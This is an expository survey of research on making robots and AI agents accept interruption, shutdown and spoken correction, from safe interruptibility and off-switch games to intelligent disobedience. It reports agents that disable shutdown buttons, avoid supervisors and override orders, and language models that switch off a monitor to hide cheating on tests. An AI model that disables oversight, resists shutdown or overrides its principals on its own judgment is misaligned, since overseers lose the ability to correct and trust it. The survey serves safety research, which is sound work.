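*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) changes how a robot learns from interruptions. Its example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or get a larger reward for fetching them from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot learns from these interrupted trips as if they were part of the task, it has a reason to stay indoors.

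Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, imposed from outside. If $\pi$ is the robot's normal policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is what it does when interrupted, such as standing still, the robot's actual behaviour in state $s$ is

$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\, \pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - \theta_t I(s)\bigr)\, \pi(a \mid s).$$

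Here $I(s)$ is 1 when there is a stop command and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the robot acts on the command at time $t$. A learner is *safely interruptible* if interruptions, however frequent, don't prevent its normal policy $\pi$ from approaching the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Whether a robot has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Two classic methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a running estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step they move that estimate toward a target:

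$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state and $\gamma$ discounts the future. Sarsa uses the action that the robot really takes next. If the supervisor has just stopped the robot, that action is standing still, and its low value drags down the estimate for the route past the supervisor. In the delivery example, Sarsa learns that this route is worth 7. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new state, which is to carry on, so it learns that the route is worth 10 and keeps taking it.

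Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They then modified Sarsa to make it safely interruptible. The modified version, Safe Sarsa, updates its estimate with an action drawn from the robot's normal policy even when the supervisor has forced a different one. They also proved that an idealised agent, too demanding for any real computer, can learn to act well in every computable deterministic environment and still be safely interruptible in a weaker sense. Great learning ability therefore doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption.

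Orseau and Armstrong described Q-learning as learning about the best policy and Sarsa as learning about the policy in use. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) found that this distinction doesn't predict which learners ignore interruptions. For example, one generalised form of Sarsa ends up behaving like Q-learning. Engineers therefore have to check each algorithm separately. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether the ability to ignore interruptions extends to policy search, the family of methods that adjust a policy directly. That is a large gap, because modern reward training for neural networks relies heavily on these methods.

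The proof also requires the robot to disobey sometimes while it learns. If every stop command worked, the robot might never learn the value of carrying on, so $\theta_t$ has to start below 1 and rise toward it. One permitted schedule is $\theta_t = 1 - c'/\log t$, with $c'$ between 0 and 1. At $c' = 1$, a robot would still ignore about 7% of stop commands after a million steps, or roughly nine hours at 30 movements a second. A smaller $c'$ reduces that share, but this part of the training is still better done in simulation than near a person.

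If an engineer uses speech as feedback by deducting points each time the supervisor has to speak, the deduction becomes part of the task's reward. Even a robot trained with Q-learning will then learn to avoid places where people speak to it, though the engineer only meant to teach it to make fewer mistakes.

### Rewarding the robot as if it had refused

The newest of these methods gives the robot a way to refuse and then rewards it for not using it. In *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026), each action has two parts: what the robot does, and whether it accepts a correction that arrives meanwhile. Refusing costs nothing, which removes any reason to take a detour to avoid being corrected. The robot's reward for an action is then the value that the action would have had if the robot had refused, plus a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting:

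$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{I}(i = 1).$$

The subscript is 0 for refusing and 1 for accepting, and $\mathbb{I}(i=1)$ is 1 if the robot accepts and 0 otherwise. $Q$ is the robot's prediction of the reward that would follow under the original goal. The robot receives $R_C$ when it chooses the action, before carrying it out, and gives no weight to later rewards. An interruption therefore comes too late to reduce $R_C$.

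In the delivery example, with a bonus of 1 point, the values change as follows.

| Choice | Original value | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Past the supervisor, refusing | 10 | 10 |
| Past the supervisor, accepting | 7 | **11** |
| Back corridor, refusing | 8 | 8 |
| Back corridor, accepting | 8 | 9 |

Under the original goal, the robot would take the short route and refuse to stop. If an engineer only removed the option to refuse, the robot would take the corridor instead, because that would earn 8 points and the short route 7. If the engineer gave it 6 points for each interruption, an interrupted delivery would earn 11 points and an uninterrupted one 10, so the robot would gain by provoking its supervisor to interrupt. Under the new values, it takes the short route and accepts the correction.

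Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that places no value on which goal the agent has. The method doesn't reduce performance before the first correction arrives, provided that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent is pursuing. The proof also covers corrections that interrupt an action, which matters most when the robot is already moving a cup.

Hudson tested the method in two small simulated grid worlds. In the first, an agent on its way to a goal crossed a square that sent an authorised shutdown signal 90% of the time. The agent could accept the signal, refuse it, or press a button beforehand to disable it. Over 64 training runs, the transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89% of tests, close to the maximum. A standard agent accepted in 6% and refused in 78%. Extra points for accepting barely helped, raising acceptance to only 9% with a large reward and leaving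 it at 6% with a small one. When Hudson removed the option to refuse, the agent pressed the disabling button in 62.5% of tests and never accepted a shutdown.

The second world reproduced the earshot problem. Agents collected fruit, and picking supervised unripe fruit usually triggered a correction that changed their goal. A standard agent picked supervised and unsupervised unripe fruit about equally often and refused nearly all corrections. The agent that couldn't refuse corrections learned to avoid supervision. Where fruit was plentiful, it picked an average of 5.15 unsupervised unripe fruits and 0.33 supervised ones. The transformed agent picked supervised fruit readily and accepted 98% of the corrections.

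A third experiment gave three language models programming problems that they could solve only by cheating on the tests. Hudson told the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop them if it detected the cheating. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time on average. With a prompt that described the transformed goal, the figure fell to 1%. But that prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, without actually disabling it, while the other prompts gave them the goal of not getting caught. The drop therefore shows only that the models could follow the description, which is far easier than learning the disposition through training.

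Hudson points out that the method doesn't discourage the robot from avoiding the supervisor when it loses no points by doing so. If the back corridor were also worth 10 points, the transformed robot would have no preference between the routes, and at 10.5 it would choose the corridor. The supervisor would then be out of earshot, even though the robot hadn't gone there to escape correction. Safe interruptibility has the same weakness. Both methods remove a reason to avoid the supervisor without adding a reason to stay within hearing, and a robot supervised by voice can easily move out of earshot by accident.

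### Deference above the task, or in place of it

A designer can add that reason explicitly. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five objectives in order of priority: defer to the human, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and, last, do the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum,

$$U = \alpha_1 U_1 + \alpha_2 U_2 + \alpha_3 U_3 + \alpha_4 U_4 + \alpha_5 U_5,$$

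with weights far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer. If task scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, one of the conditions is

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5.$$

With $B = 10$ and weights of 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1, an agent that doesn't wait for the human loses $2 \times 43 = 86$ points, because its deference score is $-1$ instead of $+1$. The most it could gain by not waiting is 85 points: 44 for truthfulness, 21 for avoiding irreversible effects and 20 for the task. It can't gain any on the second objective, because waiting already leaves the switch intact.

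That second objective applies directly to the earshot problem because it deducts points for any change in the predicted chance that a shutdown command will work. If moving into the corridor cut that chance from 95% to 20%, then at a weight of 30 the robot would lose 22.5 points, far more than the one point it gains there. As written, though, the formula deducts as much for an increase as for an equal decrease, so the robot would also lose points for moving closer to hear better or repairing a faulty microphone. A version for speech should deduct points only for decreases.

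Nayebi's guarantees rest on assumptions that fit a voice-supervised robot badly. To defer, the agent proposes an action and waits for the human to answer ON or OFF. A robot steadying a tipping cup can't ask permission for every movement, and "a bit to the left" means neither ON nor OFF. The proof that deference also leaves the human better off further assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever the action looks worse than stopping, given what they can see, and that stopping does no harm on average. Without these assumptions, a perfectly corrigible agent can still be harmful, and Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to the human implies the other.

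Real robots also have to learn these objectives from data. Nayebi shows that the probability of a safety failure in a single step is at most $C\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ combines errors in the learned objectives and in planning, and $C$ shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow. But larger weights also magnify any error in the objective they multiply. Nayebi lists robotic control among the areas that need more work, because a robot's possible movements are continuous.

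Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, go further and drop the separate task goal. Their agent's only aim is to keep a designated person, the "principal", able to understand, direct and correct it. It fetches coffee when asked only because ignoring the request would weaken the principal's control. It has much less reason to resist being stopped because it has no task goal of its own to protect.

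Their proposal deals more directly with speech than the others do. In one of their short scenarios, an agent decides to learn English so that the principal can correct it in words. In another, it reasons that failing to obey a spoken command even once would take power away from the principal. By that reasoning, a robot would stay within earshot and get its microphone repaired so that it could hear its supervisor's corrections.

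There is little evidence for this idea. Harms told Wilbin, in an interview recorded in October 2025, that essentially no empirical work had followed up on it. Potham and Harms suggest that corrigibility might reinforce itself, because a slightly corrigible agent would help people make it more corrigible. *The Veto Variable* discusses a similar argument, that training that rewards deference could make deference stable, and concludes that no result yet settles the question.

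### From a button to a voice

Nearly all of this work assumes that the command arrives clearly. Soares and colleagues assume a button, and Orseau and Armstrong assume a remote control or a digitally signed message. Hudson's agents accept corrections only through "designated channels", but a robot's microphone picks up speech from other sources too, such as a television. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) comes closer to speech by replacing the button with any kind of shutdown request, though the robot must still recognise when someone has made one.

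In the formula for safe interruptibility, $I(s)$ describes when the robot treats itself as interrupted. For a voice-supervised robot, this depends on the speech recogniser. If the recogniser misses the word "stop", $I(s)$ is 0 and the robot carries on. The theorem still holds, because it concerns what the robot learns from the interruptions it registers, so a robot could satisfy it and still fail to stop when told to.

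"Stop" is the spoken command most like a button, because the robot can obey it without interpreting the scene. To obey "no, not there", the robot has to work out what the supervisor means, using the same model of the scene that may have caused the error. Deference can make it act on its interpretation without arguing, but that interpretation may still be wrong. A partial solution is for the robot to halt when it hears "no" and work out the rest while stationary.

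### When the supervisor is wrong

Critics of immediate obedience point out that supervisors make mistakes too, and that a robot that obeys literally throws away whatever it knows that they don't. The usual reply is that a wrongly obeyed stop is cheap. Let $q$ be the probability that a stop command is justified, $c$ the cost of stopping for nothing and $H$ the cost of ignoring a justified command. Obeying is the better policy when

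$$q > \frac{c}{c + H}.$$

If ignoring a justified stop command gets someone scalded, and that is 50 times as bad as the delay from a needless stop, the robot should obey even if only one stop command in fifty is justified. The designer can do this calculation in advance, so the robot doesn't have to estimate $q$, the probability that a command is justified, while the cup is moving, when its estimate would be least reliable.

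Obeying at once fails where stopping is itself dangerous. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent constructing a building should let go of its heavy machinery's controls as soon as it receives a shutdown signal, since that could endanger people nearby. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* allows for such cases by defining the desired behaviour relative to particular circumstances. In one of Potham and Harms's scenarios, an agent is painting a car when the principal tells it to shut down, and it asks whether to stop immediately or put the paint away first. That works for paint, but with a hot pan the accident could happen before the robot gets an answer. The designer of a fast robot has to decide in advance what "stop" means for each kind of load, for example that the arm holds a full cup level instead of going limp.

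The argument that obeying a mistaken command does little harm also applies to little besides stopping. "Let go" and "pour it now" are corrections too, and obeying either at the wrong moment can do harm that no later correction will undo. Potham and Harms openly accept that obedience can lead to irreversible harm. In another of their scenarios, the principal orders the agent to kill a burglar. The agent warns that killing is irreversible and suggests disabling him instead. The principal insists, adding that time is short, and the agent obeys. Potham and Harms count this as correct behaviour for a corrigible agent.

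## Treat the words as evidence about what the supervisor wants

A supervisor can misspeak or misjudge the scene, but also knows things the robot doesn't, above all what they want. Some researchers therefore treat a correction as useful but fallible evidence of the supervisor's aims. On this view, the robot should work out which aims would lead a person to say those words in this situation and act on those aims, which usually means doing what the person said.

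*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two people who interrupt a self-driving car. The car should give control to an owner who tries to take over because it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident. The car may receive the same signal in both cases, so it has to use information about the person and the road to decide.

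### Why an uncertain robot leaves its off switch alone

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a robot would have its own reasons to let a human stop it. Their robot is designed to benefit the human but is uncertain of $U$, the value of its planned action to the human. Switching off is worth 0. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. The human knows $U$ and, if rational, stops the robot whenever $U$ is negative.

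Letting the human decide keeps the good outcomes and removes the bad ones. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a digital assistant must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, she agrees only when the value is positive. That happens 60% of the time, and those bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth $0.6 \times 30 = 18$.

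In general, the robot's gain from letting a rational human decide, compared with the better of its other two options, is

$$\Delta = \min\bigl\{\,P(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0],\;\; P(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,\bigr\}.$$

For the hotel, this is $0.4 \times 20 = 8$. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

This result gives the robot a reason to stay within hearing, which safe interruptibility and Hudson's method do not. If its supervisor's corrections are worth 8 points to a delivery robot, it will accept a detour that loses it up to 8 points to stay in earshot. The robot gains only if the human's decision is linked to $U$. It gains nothing from an off switch that lightning might trip at random, because lightning carries no information about whether the action is good.

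The incentive to ask shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. Suppose the assistant now expects a value between −10 and 90, so it is 90% sure that its owner will like the hotel. Booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the gain from asking has fallen from 8 points to half a point. At complete certainty the gain is zero, and any chance of a mistaken order then makes overriding the human look better. *The AI Off-Switch Problem as a Signalling Game* (Benavoli et al., 2025) similarly concludes, using real machine learning models, that a system leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human values.

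Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered humans who make mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. The probability that such a human allows the action is

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where a $\beta$ near 0 describes someone who is almost always right, and a very large $\beta$ someone who might as well toss a coin. If the robot's estimate of $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its gain from deferring becomes

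$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{override}).$$

The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overrode its best guess at random. The first term offsets that loss, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for a car driving a toddler to preschool to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car knows what to do and the toddler doesn't. They add that this argument clearly doesn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. A person in a wheelchair who can't push the arm away can still judge where the cup is going.

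In the simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty about what people wanted. More uncertainty than that made it more likely to defer but less useful, so a designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, and a robot arm has very many possible movements.

The game also assumes that asking has no downside, which is as unrealistic for a moving robot as the waiting in Nayebi's scheme. The robot's closest equivalent to asking is to carry on while keeping the stop command working. That protects the supervisor only if the command can take effect in time.

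Another assumption is that the human knows everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the human and the machine each see part of the situation. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files. It can see whether the code is meant for an old or a new operating system, but only the human knows which system the computer runs. Matching code earns 3 points on the old system and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new system loses 1 point, and new code on the old system loses 5.

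If the assistant always asks, the human does best by approving everything on the new system and nothing on the old one, which earns an average of 1 point. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Under the best joint policy, the assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational. It wouldn't need to do this if it could tell the human which code it had. A robot that can feel a cup slipping is in a similar position, and it may not have time to explain this to its supervisor.

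### When inference beats obedience

The off-switch game takes the robot's beliefs as given. Milli and colleagues studied a robot that has to form its beliefs from the orders it receives. In each round the human orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed or distance from the face. The human knows the weights $\theta$ and the robot doesn't. Better orders are more likely, but any order is possible:

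$$P(\text{order } a \mid \theta) \;\propto\; e^{\,\theta \cdot \phi(a)/\beta},$$

where $\phi(a)$ lists the features of action $a$, and $\beta$ again measures how error-prone the human is. Milli and colleagues compared a robot that follows every order with one that estimates $\theta$ from all the orders so far and then does whatever is best under that estimate.

The second robot can do better than the obedient one in a simple case. Suppose someone asks for their cup with the handle on the right on nine mornings and on the left on the tenth. The second robot assumes that they misspeak one time in ten, and it starts with even odds on which side they prefer. After the tenth request, the odds are $9^8$ to 1, or about 43 million to 1, that they prefer the right. The obedient robot turns the handle to the left that morning, while the second robot leaves it on the right and is almost certainly correct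 if its assumptions hold.

Milli and colleagues proved that this advantage is general. A robot that averages over every $\theta$, weighted by probability, never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better whenever the human is imperfect. It must sometimes disobey to do better, because a robot that follows every order can't outperform the person giving them. In their simulations, which had ten actions and ten features, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. When the human made more errors, the robot gained more in the end but took longer to learn.

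The method of inference affects how the robot responds to its first few orders. One common method, maximum likelihood, picks the $\theta$ that makes the orders so far most probable. A maximum-likelihood robot will follow a first order if any value of $\theta$ would make the ordered action the best one. Milli and colleagues proved that no other robot of this kind is more obedient at the start. The averaging robot also relies on a prior, its estimate of $\theta$ before anyone has spoken, and a strong prior can outweigh the first order.

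Maximum likelihood is also less sensitive to a wrong estimate of how often the human errs. A wrong $\beta$ scales all the estimated weights by the same factor, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. For the averaging robot, $\beta$ determines how much the orders count relative to the prior, so a wrong value can change what the robot does. The averaging robot is the best in theory, but only if its model is right. When a cup is about to tip, the first correction may be the only one, so the robot's readiness to follow it matters more than an advantage that builds up over many rounds.

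All of this assumes that the robot's list of features is complete. On the tenth morning, the person might have asked for the handle on the left because their right hand hurt. The model treats preferences as fixed and has no feature for a sore hand, so it interprets the request as a slip of the tongue and overrides it, even though the request matters more that day than on any other.

A missing feature can even keep the robot from ever obeying a sensible order. Suppose the robot can stop the cup 5, 10 or 15 centimetres from the person's mouth, and distance is the only feature in its model. A negative weight on distance makes 5 centimetres the best choice, and a positive weight makes it 15. No weight makes 10 the best choice, so the robot never stops there, however often the person asks.

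In the simulations, a robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features when in doubt.

They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and checks how often its own inference would have led it to the same actions. If the two often disagree, the model is probably missing a feature, and the robot keeps obeying. This helped when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. But the test detects only missing features that show up during the trial period, so it would miss, for example, a hand that starts to hurt on the eleventh morning.

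They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them "err on the side of obedience". Their set-up probably understates the case for caution, because each round was independent and a wrong action lost the robot only that round's reward. In a physical task, a mistake can cause an injury, such as a scald, that lasts for days.

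### What the timing of a correction adds

The timing of a correction can help show what a supervisor wants, as can its content. If a robot passes one cup and its supervisor says "no" just as it moves toward the next, the supervisor probably wanted the first. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) tested whether a robot can use such timing. It used recordings of 120 people, each of whom supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a shape into the hole of the matching colour. The arm sometimes headed for the wrong hole or missed the holes altogether, and people could correct it at any time by moving the gripper by hand.

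From part of these recordings, a model learned how likely people were to step in at each moment, given the arm's planned path $\xi$ and the correct goal $g$. Bayes' rule then turns the question round. If every goal is equally likely at first, a correction at time $t_c$ gives

$$P(g \mid t_c, \xi) \;\propto\; P(t_c \mid g, \xi).$$

Wang and colleagues combined this timing with where the person took hold of the gripper and which way they first moved it. For corrections in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the path, the combination located the goal better than timing or movement alone. Once they included the latest corrections, adding timing made the estimate worse than movement alone, because people who stepped in late were often already holding the gripper close to the goal. Timing also didn't improve the estimate when the model was given the place where people let go.

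Everyone in the experiment corrected the robot by hand, so the benefit for speech is a guess. It could be larger, since a bare "no" doesn't indicate a direction the way a push does. But speech also makes the timing of a correction harder to determine. Because talking and speech recognition both take time, a robot would have to match the word to what its arm was doing earlier, when the person decided to speak. *Yell At Your Robot* roughly allows for this delay by storing the two seconds before each interruption.

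### How sure a robot must be to ignore "stop"

The disagreement with the defenders of obedience is clearest for the stop command. Suppose a supervisor says "stop" in 95% of cases where carrying on is wrong and in 10% of cases where it is right. Wrongly carrying on costs 100 points and wrongly stopping costs 5. The rule from the previous section, $q > c/(c+H)$, tells the robot to stop if the chance that carrying on is wrong exceeds $5/105$, or 4.8%. The defenders of obedience want the designer to apply this rule in advance. On the evidence view, the robot applies it to its own estimate. If that estimate was $p$ before the command, then afterwards it is

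$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{"stop"}) = \frac{0.95\,p}{0.95\,p + 0.10\,(1-p)}.$$

| Chance of being wrong, before | After "stop" | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | Stops |
| 1% | 8.8% | Stops |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | Carries on |

The robot's estimate in the first row was already above 4.8%, so it should have stopped before anyone spoke. The command changes what the robot does only if its estimate beforehand is between about 0.5% and 4.8%. Below that range, the robot ignores the command.

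The error rates in this example are realistic. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with 60 people and a similar task, which compared a robot that planned 75% of its placements correctly with one that planned only 25% correctly. People missed 2.8% of the corrections that the better robot needed and interfered with 9.8% of the placements it would have got right. With the worse robot, they missed 11.3% and interfered with 2.0%. A correction therefore multiplies the odds that the planned placement is wrong by about 10 for the better robot and by about 44 for the worse one. The better robot also starts out more likely to be right, so if both robots reason this way, it will be harder to stop.

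Treating silence as approval can make matters worse, because the supervisor may have been slow to notice. At the rates in the example, a moment's silence lowers the robot's estimate from 1% to 0.06%. If the supervisor then says "stop" about the same movement, the estimate rises only to 0.5%, and the robot carries on.

Defenders of obedience object that the 0.1% in the bottom row comes from the same model that may be steering the cup to the wrong place. Carey built a small game to show how serious this problem can be. A robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 point and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In one case in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot count the −50 as +54. The faulty robot then expects at least 2 points from the risky option whatever it learns about the human's preferences, so no instruction can change its choice. The human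 loses points on average, whatever they say. When Carey hard-coded the robot to obey a shutdown command, the human could gain 0.9 points on average, but only if the robot could not avoid the place where the command could reach it.

Neth shows that a robot can stop deferring even if its model isn't faulty. An owner's answer may sometimes fail to match her real preference, for instance because a noisy channel garbles her speech. If that happens more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant that is 90% sure about the hotel expects to do better by booking without asking. The threshold is so low partly because a bad booking loses only 5 points on average. A bad outcome with a hot drink does far more harm, so the robot should tolerate much noisier speech before it stops deferring.

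One answer to Neth is that a robot with good reason to doubt what it hears shouldn't always defer, and he accepts this if the robot has a reasonable prior. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly, since the robot would defer while it learned them. If deference depends on the prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

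Learning can also remove the robot's reason to defer. Once it has gathered all the evidence it can, it expects to gain nothing more from its supervisor, even if it has drawn the wrong conclusion. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) traces this objection to MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, which raised it against Russell's research group at Berkeley. The post gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged a related risk, that a robot with another source of information about what people want may have a reason to disable the off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

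Supporters of the evidence view can reply that, given these numbers, the robot should be less confident, and that this need not slow its work much. A designer could require the robot to always assume at least a 1% chance that it is wrong. While the supervisor is silent, 1% is below the 4.8% threshold, so the robot keeps working normally. Hearing "stop" raises the estimate to at least 8.8%, so in this example the robot obeys every stop command.

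Repeating a command also helps, but the repeat is rarely independent evidence, because someone who has misjudged the scene will repeat the command for the same reason. If it were independent, a second "stop" would take even the robot in the bottom row from 0.9% to 8.3%. The cup will also have moved further by the time the supervisor repeats the command.

The limit on confidence still depends on the robot's other estimates. If the robot has concluded that its supervisor is nervous and says "stop" in half the cases where nothing is wrong, the command raises its estimate that something is wrong only from 1% to 1.9%, and it carries on. The limit also wouldn't help Carey's faulty robot, which misjudges what outcomes are worth. To be reliable, the limit would have to be a fixed rule that the rest of the model can't override, and for the stop command that would amount to obedience.

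Treating the words as evidence is more useful when the supervisor asks for something riskier than stopping. Suppose the command is "let go", the cup is full, and the penalties are reversed, with 100 for wrongly obeying and 5 for wrongly holding on. The robot should let go only if it is more than 95% sure that letting go is right. If it starts at 50% and the supervisor is as reliable as before, hearing the command raises its confidence to only 90%, so it should keep holding the cup.

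## Refuse when obeying would cause harm the supervisor cannot see

When a guide dog's handler says "forward" at the kerb and a car is coming, the dog stays where it is. The handler clearly wants to cross the road but doesn't know about the car, so a better guess at what the handler wants wouldn't help. Researchers call this *intelligent disobedience*, which means refusing a command because obeying it would cause harm that the speaker hasn't seen.

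A guide dog overrules few of the handler's decisions. Hayamizu, DeFazio and colleagues (2026), in *From Woofs to Words*, explain that the handler chooses the route and the dog helps to avoid obstacles, though people often imagine that the handler simply follows the dog. Guide dogs are also rigorously selected, since training takes years and fewer than half of the dogs at training centres graduate. Hayamizu and colleagues built a robot guide dog that discusses routes with its handler and describes the surroundings, but they left disobedience out of its design. In their trial with legally blind volunteers, an expert operator controlled the robot's movements for safety.

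### Deciding when to refuse

*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) describes a mechanism that lets a robot reject directives and explain why, and demonstrates it in a simple scenario. A robot told to pour the tea must know how to pour and be able to reach the pot, but Briggs said in Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No* that knowledge and ability aren't enough. According to *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025), Briggs and Scheutz's account also includes competing goals, social obligations and the likely consequences of complying. For example, the robot may be busy with something more urgent, the speaker may be a visiting child, or the cup may be resting on someone's lap.

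Mirsky wants machines to look beyond the single command to the plan behind it. A guide robot might be able to make the next turn safely, although the route leads to a crossing that its handler can't use safely. It should then propose another route straight away. Mirsky describes five steps, developed with Peter Stone, that come before any override:

1. Keep standing aims in view, such as the handler's safety.
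2. Work out what the person is asking for now.
3. Infer how the person expects to achieve it.
4. Check whether that plan conflicts with any of the aims.
5. If it does, suggest an alternative, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the command.

Time-critical tasks rarely leave time for discussion, so the robot has to obey or override the command and explain itself afterwards. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) argues that the wording of a refusal also matters, but when a car is approaching, the robot has time for only about one word.

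Mirsky also sorts disobedience by how much autonomy the machine has.

| Level | What the machine does by itself | An example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Repeats fixed motions | None, though a faulty motor can look like it |
| 1 | Supports a person's own actions | A grammar checker corrects a serious error after the user has dismissed the suggestion |
| 2 | Handles well-defined parts of a task | A robot vacuum won't go on cleaning with a small animal in its path |
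| 3 | Handles everything in some conditions | A surgical robot pauses a surgeon's suturing when it detects bleeding |
| 4 | Handles everything within limits, and people can override it | A warehouse robot crosses a restricted zone in an emergency |
| 5 | Handles everything | A farm-management system switches the farm to a different kind of plant |

A guide dog that won't step forward shows level 2 disobedience, and one that pulls its handler away from an obstacle shows level 3. Higher levels are much harder to defend, because a machine that is mistaken at level 4 breaks a limit that someone set for a reason, whereas a dog that is mistaken at level 2 only leaves its handler on the kerb. A robot carrying a cup under spoken supervision probably has level 4 autonomy, because it acts continuously and a person can override it. That doesn't mean it should have level 4 disobedience, since the guide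 dog example supports only modest disobedience.

Mirsky also says that researchers should start with fully cooperative settings and clearly defined boundaries, and that human designers should keep ultimate control. Others can exploit a machine's ability to disobey by tricking it into overriding its own safeguards. A refusal that looks wrong to the supervisor may also reduce their trust, even if it prevented an accident.

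### A game for a handler and a guide

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the guide dog's situation as a game between a leader and a follower. At each step the leader proposes an action, which happens if the follower obeys. Otherwise nothing changes. Some actions reach the goal, some harm the leader and the rest do neither. The leader can recognise actions that reach the goal but can't tell harmful ones from neutral ones, while the follower can tell all three kinds apart.

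The leader gains a point for reaching the goal and loses one for coming to harm. The follower's payoffs depend only on safety:

$$r_F = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{for refusing a harmful action,} \\ -1 & \text{for refusing a harmless one,} \\ -1 & \text{for obeying a harmful one,} \\ \;\;\,0 & \text{for obeying a harmless one.} \end{cases}$$

In a single round, the follower does best by refusing harmful actions and obeying all others. The leader can then propose an action without knowing whether it is dangerous. The follower needs no reward for reaching the goal. Hornig and Mirsky consider this an advantage because a designer could build the follower to attend only to safety.

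Real robots are less certain than this follower. If a robot estimates the probability of harm as $p$, refusing has an average payoff of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ and obeying has an average payoff of $-p$. Refusing is better when $p$ exceeds one third, so with these payoffs a guide robot would lead its handler into the road at a 30% risk of an accident. This happens because a needless wait and an injury carry the same penalty. If the penalty for harm were 50 points instead of one, the robot would refuse at a risk of about 2%.

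Longer games bring another problem, which Hornig and Mirsky call a *safety trap*: a set of situations in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads back into the set. The leader stays safe there but never reaches the goal. The follower earns a point for every harmful proposal it refuses. If half the proposals are harmful, a hundred steps in the trap earn it 50 points, while guiding the leader to the goal earns nothing. A robot trained on these payoffs would have a reason to seek out places where its supervisor gives dangerous orders.

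Hornig and Mirsky argue that optimal play reaches the goal whenever a safe path exists. The argument is convincing when only one step remains, because the leader keeps proposing the final action and the follower loses a point for each refusal. Farther from the goal, the leader has to choose actions that eventually lead there, but cannot tell a neutral step toward the goal from a neutral step into a trap. A designer could at least remove the follower's reason to prefer the trap by deducting points for harm and awarding none for preventing it.

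The game also assumes that the surroundings don't change and that the follower never misjudges an action. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that neither assumption holds in real life, and they ran no experiments. The first assumption is the bigger problem for a moving robot. In the game, disobeying leaves everything unchanged, which fits a guide dog that refuses to leave the kerb. But a robot that disobeys "stop" keeps moving, so the game doesn't cover that command.

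### Two instructions over Überlingen

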